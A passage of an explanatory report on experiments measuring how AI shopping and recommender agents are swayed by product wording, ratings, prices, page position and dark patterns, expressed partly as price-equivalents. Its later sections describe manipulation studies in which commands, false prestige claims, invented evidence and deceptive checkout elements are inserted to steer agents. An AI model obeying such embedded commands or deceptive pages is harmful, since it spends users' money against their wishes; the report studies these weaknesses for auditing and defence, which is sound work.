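| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | −8.0 | −5.7 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

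The analysis compares the two products within each trial, so an effect of 53.3 points means that GPT-5 chose the favoured product about 77% of the time and its rival about 23%. That is a gain of about 27 points over an even split on pages without a phrase. The effects of order, rating and price below are measured the same way.

GPT-5's results show why matching matters. In the unmatched pairs, it preferred the higher-rated product by 61.8 points, which left little room for a phrase to change its choice. When the ratings were equal, it preferred the cheaper product by 75.5 points. When the price was equal too, the phrase became the main difference between the pages, and its effect rose from 21.7 to 53.3 points. This last comparison is the cleanest because it uses the same products and changes only the price. The earlier rise from 13.4 points in the unmatched pairs to 21.7 with equal ratings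 also involved a change of products.

Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents check rating first, then price, then the phrase. Other results fit this idea. Making a product clearly cheaper led agents to choose it more often, but cutting its price further had little effect. In a smaller test with three unmatched products, the highest-rated one had an advantage of 74 to 98 points in six models, while the phrases had effects of only 5 to 25 points.

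The matched condition is partly realistic for a seller. Although Alder can't copy Birch's rating, it can match Birch's price, and its product page may then have more influence on the agent's choice.

### Tie-breakers and persuasion

The largest effects in ABxLab occurred when the two products had the same price and rating, which is also when the effects are hardest to call errors. If one page adds that Wirecutter, a product-review site, has made its product a top pick, an agent that gives this any weight should choose that product every time, because nothing it can see favours the other one. By that standard, a rate of 77% is too low. The Wirecutter phrase had the largest effect in all three conditions, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller phrase.

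The unmatched pairs are a better test because the products also differ in price and rating. A large effect in these pairs, such as Claude Sonnet 4's 37.2 points, means that the agent sometimes chose the product with the phrase over one with a better rating or price. Whether that was a bad choice still depends on how informative the phrase was about quality.

The response to the free-item offer is a clearer sign that the agents overreact. Most buyers can use a second block of cheese, but few need a second video projector. With price and rating matched, the offer's average effect was 58 points for consumable goods and 49 points for durable ones, so the agents distinguished only slightly between the two.

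### The comparison with people

Cherep and colleagues recruited 30 people online, and each made 50 choices between the same unmatched pairs. The phrases had an effect of 9.9 points, mostly because of the Wirecutter phrase. The effects of higher ratings (5 points), lower prices (9.4 points) and viewing order (4 points) could all be due to chance. Cherep and colleagues note that reviews of nudges in people typically report average effects of about 6–9%, and that an extra half star raised sales by about 5% in a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair.

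The paper concludes that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension it measured, but for the phrases this is true of only some models. In the unmatched condition, the only one that people also did, the phrases had a smaller effect on nine of the 17 models, including o3, o4 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, than the 9.9 points they had on people. The effects above 50 points can't be compared with people's, because nobody gave people the fully matched pairs. People might also follow a Wirecutter recommendation most of the time if the products were otherwise equal.

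Cherep and colleagues found that the average effect of order, rating, price and phrases was larger for each of the 17 models than for people. But much of that average comes from ratings and prices, which most users would want an agent to consider. Some participants may also have clicked without much thought, since they faced 50 choices about products they would never receive. Careless answers would shrink every human effect and make the agents look more sensitive by comparison.

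The size of the effect on humans also depends on the nudge. The default in the prize game moved people by 37 points, nearly four times the 9.9 points in the shop, even though the shop figure compares the two products within a trial, which makes the effect look larger. Neither number is a general human baseline for judging agents.

### When the user states a preference

In the main ABxLab trials, the user asked only for the best product. In a further experiment with six models, Cherep and colleagues added one sentence about the user. When the agents were told that the user "doesn't trust recommendations from experts", the effect of the phrases nearly disappeared and occasionally reversed. When they were told that the user highly valued such recommendations, they chose the favoured product almost every time and mostly stopped responding to price and rating.

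Sentences about price and ratings worked the same way. An agent whose user was on a tight budget put price ahead of nearly everything else. Cherep and colleagues compare these preferences to switches, because a mild statement from the user reorganised the whole decision instead of adjusting how much each factor counted.

This is partly encouraging, because the agents could disregard the phrases when they had a reason to. The effects in the main trials were large partly because the request gave the agents no other basis for choosing. The office manager buying laptops could probably reduce Alder's influence by stating what matters. But an all-or-nothing response is also a weakness, because a user who says they value expert opinion probably doesn't mean that the agent should choose any product whose page claims an endorsement, regardless of price.

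### Eight products on a page

ABxLab's agents had to choose between two similar products. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a simulator called ACES, in which the agent picks one of eight products shown in two rows of four. The agent can't open product pages, so ACES reveals little about how agents search, but the products differ in the ways that real ones do. The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each version, they shuffled the products, randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels to some of them.

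They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a product's appeal, U, assuming that

chance of choosing product j = e^U(j) / (e^U(1) + … + e^U(8)).

Under this formula, a feature that adds b to a product's appeal multiplies its odds by e^b. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. The label therefore raises a product's chance from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9). The table shows how several changes affect a product that starts at 10%.

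| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The responses to labels look fairly sensible, since a platform's endorsement is some evidence of quality and a paid placement is not. A warning that only a few items remained had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to buy. In ABxLab, however, when price and rating were equal, every phrase shifted choices on average, including the two about scarcity. The two shops used different wording and models, but the results fit the idea that weak cues matter mainly when options are otherwise nearly equal.

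Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with an objectively right answer. They showed the agents eight products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. When one product was 1% cheaper instead, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 25.8% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in only 0.5%. Some agents hadn't noticed the difference, while others dismissed it as a display error or as too small to matter. The mistakes had small consequences, and they became rarer in most models as the price difference grew.

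A seller usually can't give its own product an "Overall Pick" label, but it can rewrite the product's title. In another experiment, the researchers gave a second AI model one product's features and its rivals' sales, and asked it to improve the product's title without inventing anything. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few had large ones. One rewrite moved the words "non-slip" and "waterproof" forward in a mousepad's title and added "large", and the mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 points. The same title didn't significantly raise the mousepad's share with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of these gains may come from making useful facts easier to find, which helps the buyer.

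### Order and position

A product's position on a page indicates its quality only if the platform ranks by quality, and in these experiments the researchers shuffled the products at random. Choosing a product because of its position is therefore the same kind of error as following an irrelevant number, though it does little harm if the products are equally good.

In ABxLab's unmatched pairs, viewing order had little clear effect on most models, but GPT-4.1 Nano chose the product it viewed first about 94% of the time. When ratings and prices were matched, order significantly affected 13 of the 17 models, nearly all of which favoured the product they viewed second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product grew from 2 points in the unmatched pairs to 47 points in the fully matched ones. GPT-5 and o3 showed no significant order preference in the matched pairs.

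In ACES, all three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, so screen layout was not the only cause. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only partly reduced the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

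These preferences can also change without warning. An earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top. A seller or platform that tuned a page for the preview would have had to retune it for the release.

Differences between products can outweigh their position. Buecheler and colleagues found that, for price-sensitive models, a small price difference could offset the advantage of the first slot. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. They suggest that what a listing displays may matter more to agents than where it appears.

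People sometimes show a stronger position bias than AI agents, as in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), where both chose songs from randomly ordered lists.

Order may matter more when an agent has to search for its evidence. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten recent models on questions about fictional people and events, so that the agents couldn't rely on memory. The first page of search results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They changed only whether the document supporting the right answer came before or after the one supporting the wrong answer. The agent could take three steps, and in each it could search or open a document.

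Putting the misleading document first made nine of the ten models give the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Too many responses from the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, were missing to tell whether it did the same. When the researchers instead put all the evidence in the prompt, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The two set-ups also differed in how much evidence the agent had, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

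The records of which documents each agent opened suggest that the two agents gave wrong answers for different reasons. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the correct document in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those trials but did in 43% of the rest, so its main problem was stopping too early. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. The three-step limit allows only one search and two documents, so agents with more steps might do better.

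## Measuring a seller's influence in money

Most of the experiments so far measured a cue by how often agents chose the product that carried it. Those rates don't show how much more a seller could charge or a user might pay. Buecheler and colleagues therefore measured cues in money. Their unit, the price-equivalent, is the price increase at which an agent is equally likely to choose the product with the cue or an otherwise identical one without it.

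### Raising the price

Each test uses two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications. The researchers add one sentence to one product's description and ask the model which product it would recommend, with "Left" and "Right" as the only allowed answers. They then raise the price of the product with the added sentence in steps, from 2% to 26%, and keep the other price fixed. They run 24 trials for each of six product pairs at each of eight prices, a total of 1,152 trials per sentence for each model.

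If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the sentence when it costs g% more, then

price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2.

The researchers estimate this point by drawing a straight line between the two nearest prices they tested. If the share were 60% at a 12% premium and 40% at an 18% premium, the price-equivalent would be 15%. A sentence that still wins at a 26% premium, the highest tested, gets only a lower bound. One that loses at equal prices gets a value of zero or less, because the researchers did not test discounts.

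### Why a choice rate hides differences

When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials. It chose headphones with the neutral sentence described earlier, about a printed serial number, 99% of the time. But the serial-number sentence had a price-equivalent of only 2.0%, compared with 12.9% for the popularity claim, or about $17 on a $130 item.

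A choice rate can't go above 100%, so once a sentence wins every trial, a stronger one can't score higher. Six of the sentences and controls that Buecheler and colleagues tested on GPT-4o won at least 95% of equal-price trials, yet their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

Choice rates can even rank cues in the opposite order from price-equivalents. Agents chose the product marked "Only a few left in stock" in 95% of equal-price trials, but the cue's price-equivalent was 1.6%. They chose the product marked "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one marked "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" in only 72% of trials, but that cue's price-equivalent was 22.3%. The stock warning is another tie-breaker that a $2 price difference can cancel, which fits what Cherep, Ma and colleagues found in ABxLab.

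### What each sentence is worth

The table gives GPT-4o's results. The dollar figures apply the headphone percentages to a $130 item.

| Sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent, headphones | On $130 | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | $1 | 1.1% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3% | $2 | 1.8% |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | $17 | 15.0% |
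| #1 best-selling, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | $28 | 21.4% |
| Recommended by experts in the right field | 100% | 19.8% | $26 | 21.6% |
| 9 in 10 keep it, against 1 in 10 returns it | 72% | 22.3% | $29 | Over 26% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% | $2 | 1.5% |
| Printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | $3 | 1.5% |

The popularity claims jump in value between 1,000 and 10,000 customers. The larger number may not be the only reason, because the wording also changes at 10,000 to call the product a best-seller. Most of the value comes from the sentence's meaning, since the 10,000-customer claim was still worth 10.6% when the other product had a neutral sentence of similar length.

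The endorsement worked only when the experts were relevant to the product. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, where "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%. GPT-4o was therefore not just reacting to the word "experts". But the endorsement didn't include the experts' names or testing methods, and the audit can't show how much of the 19.8% a careful buyer would also pay.

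For the three rewordings, an agent that responded only to the facts would have a price-equivalent of zero. GPT-4o was indifferent between "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers", and between ratings of 4.8 out of 5 and 9.6 out of 10. Its preference for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" was worth $29 on a $130 item, the clearest error in the audit. That $29 is the gap between a flattering sentence on one product and an unflattering one on the other. A seller would probably gain less, because Alder can choose its own wording but not Birch's.

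### Models that ignore prices

Price-equivalents varied greatly between models. The second column gives the result of a separate test with no added sentence, in which one of two identical products cost 10% more. Jev is the decision model that TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026).

| Model | Chose the dearer of two identical products | 10,000 customers | 100,000 customers | Experts | Keep or return | Few left |
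|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 0 or less |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | Over 110% | Over 110% | 1.9% | Over 110% | 1.2% |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.3% |

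These numbers don't rank the models by how easily a seller can persuade them. In the simplest model of choice,

price-equivalent = pull of the sentence / sensitivity to price.

Suppose a sentence adds 2 to the log odds that each of two models chooses a product. If each 1% increase in price lowers the log odds by 0.2 in the first model and by 1 in the second, the sentence offsets a 10% price increase in the first model but only a 2% increase in the second.

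In the most extreme case, Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time even when the price gap was 80%, so its users would overpay even if no seller tried to influence it. With a strong popularity claim, it kept choosing the favoured product at more than double the price. The expert endorsement did influence Claude Sonnet, despite its figure of 1.6%, because Sonnet chose the endorsed product in 75% of equal-price trials.

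Price sensitivity varies even within one model, so dividing it out wouldn't make the pulls directly comparable. Each extra 1% on the price lowered GPT-4o's log odds by about 1.1 when neither product had an added sentence, by 0.3 with the 10,000-customer claim, and by 0.1 with the keep-or-return wording. The added sentences may reduce the model's sensitivity to price. Averaging over products with different break-even points would also flatten the curve, so some of the difference may come from the calculation. The test with identical products can identify a model that ignores prices, but it can't separate persuasion from price sensitivity in a price-equivalent.

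The value of the first position on the page depends on price sensitivity in the same way. That position was worth 1.0% on GPT-4o, 14.0% on GPT-4o mini and at least 80% on Nova Micro.

### How far the figures carry

The value of the 10,000-customer claim on GPT-4o varied widely around the average, from 10.0% to more than 26% of the price across the six pairs of headphones. It was lowest for the pair that actually cost $130, where the claim was worth about $13 rather than $17. On a $150 pair of wired headphones, it was worth more than $39.

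Averages are even less reliable for Claude Sonnet. Its overall figure for the same claim was 1.8%, but the median of its six pairs was 10.0%, and the pairs' figures ranged from zero to more than 26%. The overall figure is the point where the average choice rate falls to half, and a few products whose choice rates fall quickly can pull that point down. The 1.8% therefore understates the claim's influence on Sonnet for most of the products tested.

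The measured value of a claim also depends on how researchers word and format the request. Across four wordings of the same request, GPT-4o's figure for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10.2% to 17.7%, although the four popularity claims stayed in the same order. When Buecheler and colleagues gave Jev the products as structured data instead of plain text, the claim's value rose from 2.0% to 10.8% for headphones and from 1.6% to more than 26% for coffee machines.

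They tested most cues with a single sentence, so the low value of "Only a few left in stock" might not apply to other scarcity claims. But two other studies that used different wordings also found that scarcity claims do little. The scarcity label that Allouah and colleagues tested didn't help sellers with any of their three models, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it hurt them enough that a seller would have had to cut its price by about 15% to make up for it. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that scarcity wording had almost no effect on Claude or Gemini and a modest effect on GPT-4o mini.

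The audit's conditions were unlike those of a live shop. The models could not search, read reviews or write out their reasoning before answering, and both product categories were household electronics. The main model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Wording still affects newer models, though. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tested 19 influence techniques on seven models, including GPT-5.4, and all seven changed their rankings when the wording changed but the specifications did not. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. That result can't be converted into a price, so it supports the direction of the audit's findings but not their size.

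### Other estimates in money

Allouah and colleagues calculated much larger price-equivalents from their shop. The "Overall Pick" label was worth a price increase of 65% for GPT-4.1, 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A platform's badge may be more convincing than a seller's sentence. The eight products in that shop also differed from one another, which gives an agent reasons to accept a higher price that are absent when two products are identical. A price-equivalent therefore partly measures how closely the products compete. The largest figures are also extrapolations, since about two thirds of the prices in the shop were between 26% below and 35% above the original.

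Chu and Hou's estimate is closer to the audit's. They had three models recommend skincare products and gave an unknown brand the same specifications as a famous one. The unknown brand won about 4% of the time with a neutral description and 73.3% with authoritative wording, which included invented clinical evidence. In a separate experiment, they varied the unknown brand's discount and found that a 15.3% discount produced the same win rate as the authoritative wording.

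This method has the same problem as choice rates. The win rate rose steeply with the first discount and then barely moved, so a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the price. The confidence interval for the 73.3% extends down to 58.9%, which would correspond to a discount of only about 9%. Buecheler and colleagues avoided this by raising the price of the product that carries the wording and measuring at the point where the choice is evenly split.

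### What a seller could earn

Suppose two sellers offer the same headphones for $130, each pair costs them $100 to supply, and agents that behave like GPT-4o buy 1,000 pairs. With plain pages, each seller makes 500 sales and earns $15,000. If one adds the 10,000-customer claim and keeps its price, it makes nearly every sale and earns about $30,000. If it instead raises its price by the full price-equivalent of 12.9%, to about $147, it makes 500 sales and earns about $23,400. A smaller premium that still wins most of the sales would probably earn more, but finding it requires knowing how often agents choose the product at each price.

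The price-equivalent better indicates how easily a rival can win back sales. If agents respond only to the ratio of the two prices, a rival facing the popularity claim would have to drop its price to about $115 to recover half the sales, and that price cut would halve its profit on each pair. Against the stock warning, it would have to drop its price only to about $128.

A seller can do even better by testing its wording. For five pairs of headphones, Buecheler and colleagues measured the value of nine sentences in money, picked the best sentence for each pair and then measured its value again. The chosen sentences were worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine. All five were endorsements by audio experts or engineers, so a headphone seller could probably use that kind of endorsement without testing.

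Rivals can also copy it. In another of Chu and Hou's experiments, one famous brand competed with nine unknown ones. When a single unknown brand used authoritative wording, it received about 80% of the recommendations. When all nine used it, each received less than 1% on average, and the famous brand recovered to 93.8%. Unknown brands that abstained received no recommendations, which is partly why Chu and Hou compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. But those brands had also received none before anyone used the wording, so by abstaining they gave up only a possible gain. The first seller to find an effective sentence may profit a good deal, but probably not for long if its rivals can truthfully write the same thing.

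### What an auditor should test

An auditor with a small budget might measure choice rates first and find price-equivalents only for the cues that win most often. On GPT-4o, that shortcut would have dropped the keep-or-return wording, which had a choice rate of 72%, close to the 67% for "A popular choice". Yet the keep-or-return wording was worth $29 on a $130 item, compared with $1 for "A popular choice".

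Choice rates are still useful for spotting models that choose by position, like the small Llama model, which scored close to 50% on most cues. An auditor also has to include the test with identical products, because without it a model that ignores prices will look like one that is swayed by everything sellers write.

On GPT-4o, the effects of popularity, endorsement and scarcity were roughly additive, which suggests that an auditor could save money by testing each cue separately instead of testing every combination. But the data were too sparse to rule out moderate interactions, and other models may behave differently. When Chu and Hou combined authoritative wording with social proof, the unknown brand's win rate rose from 69% to 91% on GPT-4o mini but fell from 55% to 21% on Claude Sonnet.

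The auditor should also use the instructions the agent will have in practice. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position and put price first, Claude Sonnet 4's price sensitivity more than tripled, and the "Overall Pick" label had much less effect. An office manager who tells a purchasing agent to keep costs down would therefore learn little about Alder's influence from an audit that asked only which laptop the agent would recommend.

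## Experiments and field reports on deliberate manipulation

Someone trying to steer an agent for profit usually controls only one listing among several, whereas an auditor can change prices and rerun the agent at will. The manipulator gains only if the agent picks an option it would otherwise have passed over. Several studies put researchers in the manipulator's position, but most mix framing content with instructions or false facts, so their success rates don't measure the effect of framing alone.

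### Rewriting one product description

Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beware*, showed six models a list of ten coffee machines, cameras or books and asked for suggestions. They changed one product's description at a time, but not its price, rating or features. In one version, marketing experts added a single sentence to the description. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the whole description around one persuasion technique and paraphrased the other nine descriptions so that the target's style wouldn't stand out.

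The table gives the results of the rewritten descriptions for coffee machines and cameras. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest model average, in percentage points.

| Technique | Change in how often models recommended the product |
|---|---|
| Claim of popularity | +10 to +22 |
| Announcement of a discount | +10 to +37 |
| Claim of exclusivity | −46 to −16 |
| Claim of scarcity | −23 to −14 |
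| Appeal to authority | −20 to +20 |
| Story about the product | −28 to +16 |
| Decoy | −19 to +16 |

These figures overstate the typical effect, because each average includes only the products for which the change was statistically significant. For example, the largest Llama model's 20-point gain from popularity claims on coffee machines is an average over only three of the ten products. The experts' one-sentence popularity claim was more reliable. It raised the recommendation rate by 22 to 42 points, and in every language model the change was significant for at least six of the ten coffee machines.

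The two techniques that consistently helped both make factual claims, and here the claims were false. The products were fictitious, so nobody had bought them, and the discounts were fictitious too. Filandrianos and colleagues compared announcing a discount, of about 26% on average, with halving the price. The announcement significantly changed the recommendation rate for 30 of the 60 combinations of model and coffee machine, while the real price cut did so for only 16. A model that responds more to a false discount than to a real price cut is making a mistake, but the seller has also given it false information.

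Stories come closer to pure framing, and their effects were hard to predict. For cameras, adding stories lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rate by 28 points and raised Mistral's by 14. The changes were significant for seven products with each model. A seller who didn't know which model its customers used could have lost sales by adding a story.

The attacks also worked on real Amazon listings, but on fewer products and less strongly. Popularity claims raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rate for three laptops from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13%, and 12% to 32%. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that any one addition has less effect on real descriptions because they are longer and already full of persuasive language. For example, one laptop's listing already included a claim that its processor beat a better-known one and an offer of a free memory card.

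### Prestige, commands and irrelevant remarks

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the attacker's task harder by including one option that was better by design. Models chose among about five papers, products or job candidates. The best paper had high scores from human reviewers, and the others were borderline rejections. The best product met every requirement in the user's request, and each of the others missed one. The researchers then added text to one of the inferior options and measured how often the model still picked the best one.

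Some of the additions were commands to choose the option. Some were false claims of prestige, such as that a paper came from a famous laboratory or that a chief executive had recommended a candidate. Others were irrelevant, such as a pledge to save polar bears. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task and added text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
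|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers: command | −10.5 | −14.0 | −6.0 | +4.0 |
| Papers: false prestige | −32.5 | −38.0 | −10.0 | −17.0 |
| Papers: irrelevant remark | −2.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 | −8.0 |
| Shopping: command | −46.0 | +4.5 | −8.5 | −1.5 |
| Shopping: false prestige | −10.0 | −9.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Shopping: irrelevant remark | +5.0 | −3.5 | +7.0 | −1.5 |
| Hiring: command | −39.0 | +27.0 | −20.5 | −25.0 |
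| Hiring: false prestige | −20.5 | −42.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Hiring: irrelevant remark | −19.5 | −9.0 | −10.5 | −29.0 |

The paper's text gives the largest drop due to prestige in paper review as 32.5%, for Gemini 3 Pro. In the paper's results, Gemini 3 Pro dropped 38 points, from 95% to 57%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped 32.5 points.

When models reviewed papers, a false author affiliation did more damage than a command in all four models. A filter that removed every command would therefore have missed the more effective attack. Checking the affiliation would have stopped it, as would a journal's policy of hiding authors' names from its reviewers.

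The irrelevant remarks are the only pure framing content here, and hiring was the only area where they lowered accuracy in all four models. That result calls for caution because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the unaltered hiring cases ranged from 56.5% to 91.0% between tests, although those cases contained no added text. Its unexpected gain of 27 points after a command to hire the wrong person started from one of the low scores. If the starting point can vary by more than 30 points, a drop of 9 or 10 points is weak evidence of an effect. In a separate hiring test on GPT-4o, however, an irrelevant remark raised the share of cases in which the model chose the candidate with the remark from 13% to 28%. A charitable pledge may also not be entirely irrelevant, since a recruiter could see it as evidence of character.

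### An unknown brand against a famous one

Chu and Hou's invented clinical evidence for an unknown skincare brand was a false fact too. They also tested techniques that rely more on wording and pressure, against the same famous rival with the same specifications. The table shows how often the unknown brand won with these techniques, compared with about 4% of the time with a neutral description.

| Technique | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
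|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clinical evidence | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Customer testimonials and similar | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Anchoring | 0% | 34% | 3% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Emphasis on what the buyer could lose | 0% | 25% | 2% |

The bottom three techniques worked only on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. For the other two models, the text's effect depended on whether it looked like evidence. This is probably the clearest sign in the attack studies that false facts influence models more than framing does.

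Making false evidence more aggressive can also make it less effective. Claude chose the unknown brand 14% of the time with a subtle version, 55% with a moderate one and 9% with an aggressive one, while GPT-4o mini's rate rose at each step, reaching 92.5%. Chu and Hou distinguish real certifications and trials from vague claims and inventions, and say that they used inventions to find the upper limit. Their results therefore don't show what an honest seller could achieve with a true but flattering sentence.

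When ten products had identical specifications, the models recommended the famous brand in all 670 valid trials. But when the unknown brand had better specifications, the famous one won less than 5% of the time. An advantage of 0.075 stars was enough, by interpolation, for the unknown brand to win half the comparisons. The models used the brand name to break ties, just as they use a seller's wording.

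### Interfaces built to mislead people

Sites use dark patterns to profit from choices that visitors didn't intend to make. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents against these patterns on 700 web tasks, 600 on generated sites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. A typical task was to buy a bouquet under a price limit on a page with premium shipping already selected. The pattern counted as successful if the agent ended up with the premium shipping, whether or not it also bought the right flowers.

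Four agents that ran on the same simple software fell for the patterns in 71% to 79% of attempts on the generated sites. Two agents with more elaborate software did better, at 68% and 60%. On the real sites, the rates for all six ranged from 55% to 71%. The often-quoted figure of "over 70%" is fair for the simple agents on generated sites but too high for some of the other results. The 200 human participants, who had no warning, fell for 31% of the generated patterns and 33% of the real ones.

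The six types of pattern contain very different things.

| Type | What the page contains | Agents misled | People misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | An extra cost or a preselected option | 50–86% | 55% |
| Urgency | Countdowns and claims of low stock | 50–88% | 23% |
| Misdirection | Visual emphasis, guilt or confusing questions | 47–66% | 23% |
| Social proof | Claims about other customers, possibly invented | 60–94% | 18% |
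| Obstruction | Extra steps in front of the option the user wants | 86–100% | 44% |
| Forced action | An avoidable step that appears to be required | 46–72% | 34% |

Misdirection is the type most like framing, and agents handled it better than most other types, though still much worse than people did. Social proof produced the widest gap between agents and people, but it mixes wording with claims that may be false. Sneaking and obstruction have little to do with persuasion, since an agent that leaves a box ticked may not have noticed it. Two of the six agents were at or below 63% there, close to the human rate.

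Each generated site had a control version without the dark pattern, and no agent got the unwanted result on these versions. For some types of pattern this was inevitable, since an agent can't leave a box ticked if there is no box. Agents also completed at least 98.7% of the same tasks on the control versions, so the difficulty of the sites doesn't explain their failures when the pattern was present.

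Cuvin and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. Dark patterns misled the smallest of four Qwen models (3 billion parameters) in 38.5% of attempts and the largest (72 billion) in 73.7%. But the smallest model reached the user's goal in only 11.7% of attempts, and in at least about half it did neither what the user wanted nor what the site wanted. An agent that gets lost before the checkout can't fall for a trick there, so part of this trend is due to growing competence. The same objection applies to the finding that patterns misled Gemini 2.5 Flash more often when it was allowed to reason more.

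In one example, Gemini's reasoning went wrong after a pop-up urged shoppers to secure a particular air fryer before it disappeared. With little room to reason, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought another model. With much more room, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible clue that the air fryer was worthwhile and bought it.

### Seven tricks at the checkout

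Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, introduced WebDecept, which inserts deceptive elements into a mock shop while an agent is using it. They tested five agents on 45 shopping tasks with seven deceptive patterns. They used two prompts, one that only warned the agent that websites might not be trustworthy and one that gave detailed rules, such as ignoring pop-ups and checking before payment that the cart held only what the user had asked for and that the total was right.

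An agent failed if it interacted with the deceptive element or went on to pay despite it. The ranges cover the five agents and include only runs that reached the point where the pattern appeared.

| Pattern | Content | Failures with a warning | Failures with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | A promotion that asks for a click | 0–100% | 0–41% |
| Pop-up tailored to the task | The same, with a more relevant message | 2–100% | 0–89% |
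| Banner | A promotion within the page | 0% | 0% |
| Banner tailored to the task | The same, with a more relevant message | 0–47% | 0–7% |
| Redirected link | A link that leads somewhere else | 100% | 84–100% |
| Added cart item | A product or donation nobody requested | 100% | 11–27% |
| Inflated total | A false sum at the checkout | 100% | 75–100% |

None of these is a clean test of framing content. The pop-ups contain a request to click, the inflated total is false, and the redirected link and added item change the site itself. A third-party seller like Alder couldn't do any of this through its own product description.

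Rules in the prompt helped a lot against pop-ups and added items but hardly at all against redirected links and inflated totals, so Shi and colleagues call prompt-based constraints often insufficient. GPT-5.1, which never clicked an ordinary pop-up, paid every time when the total was 20% too high, even with a rule telling it to compare the total with the items. It caught the problem more often when the total was 50% or 100% too high. Apparently it didn't add up the items carefully.

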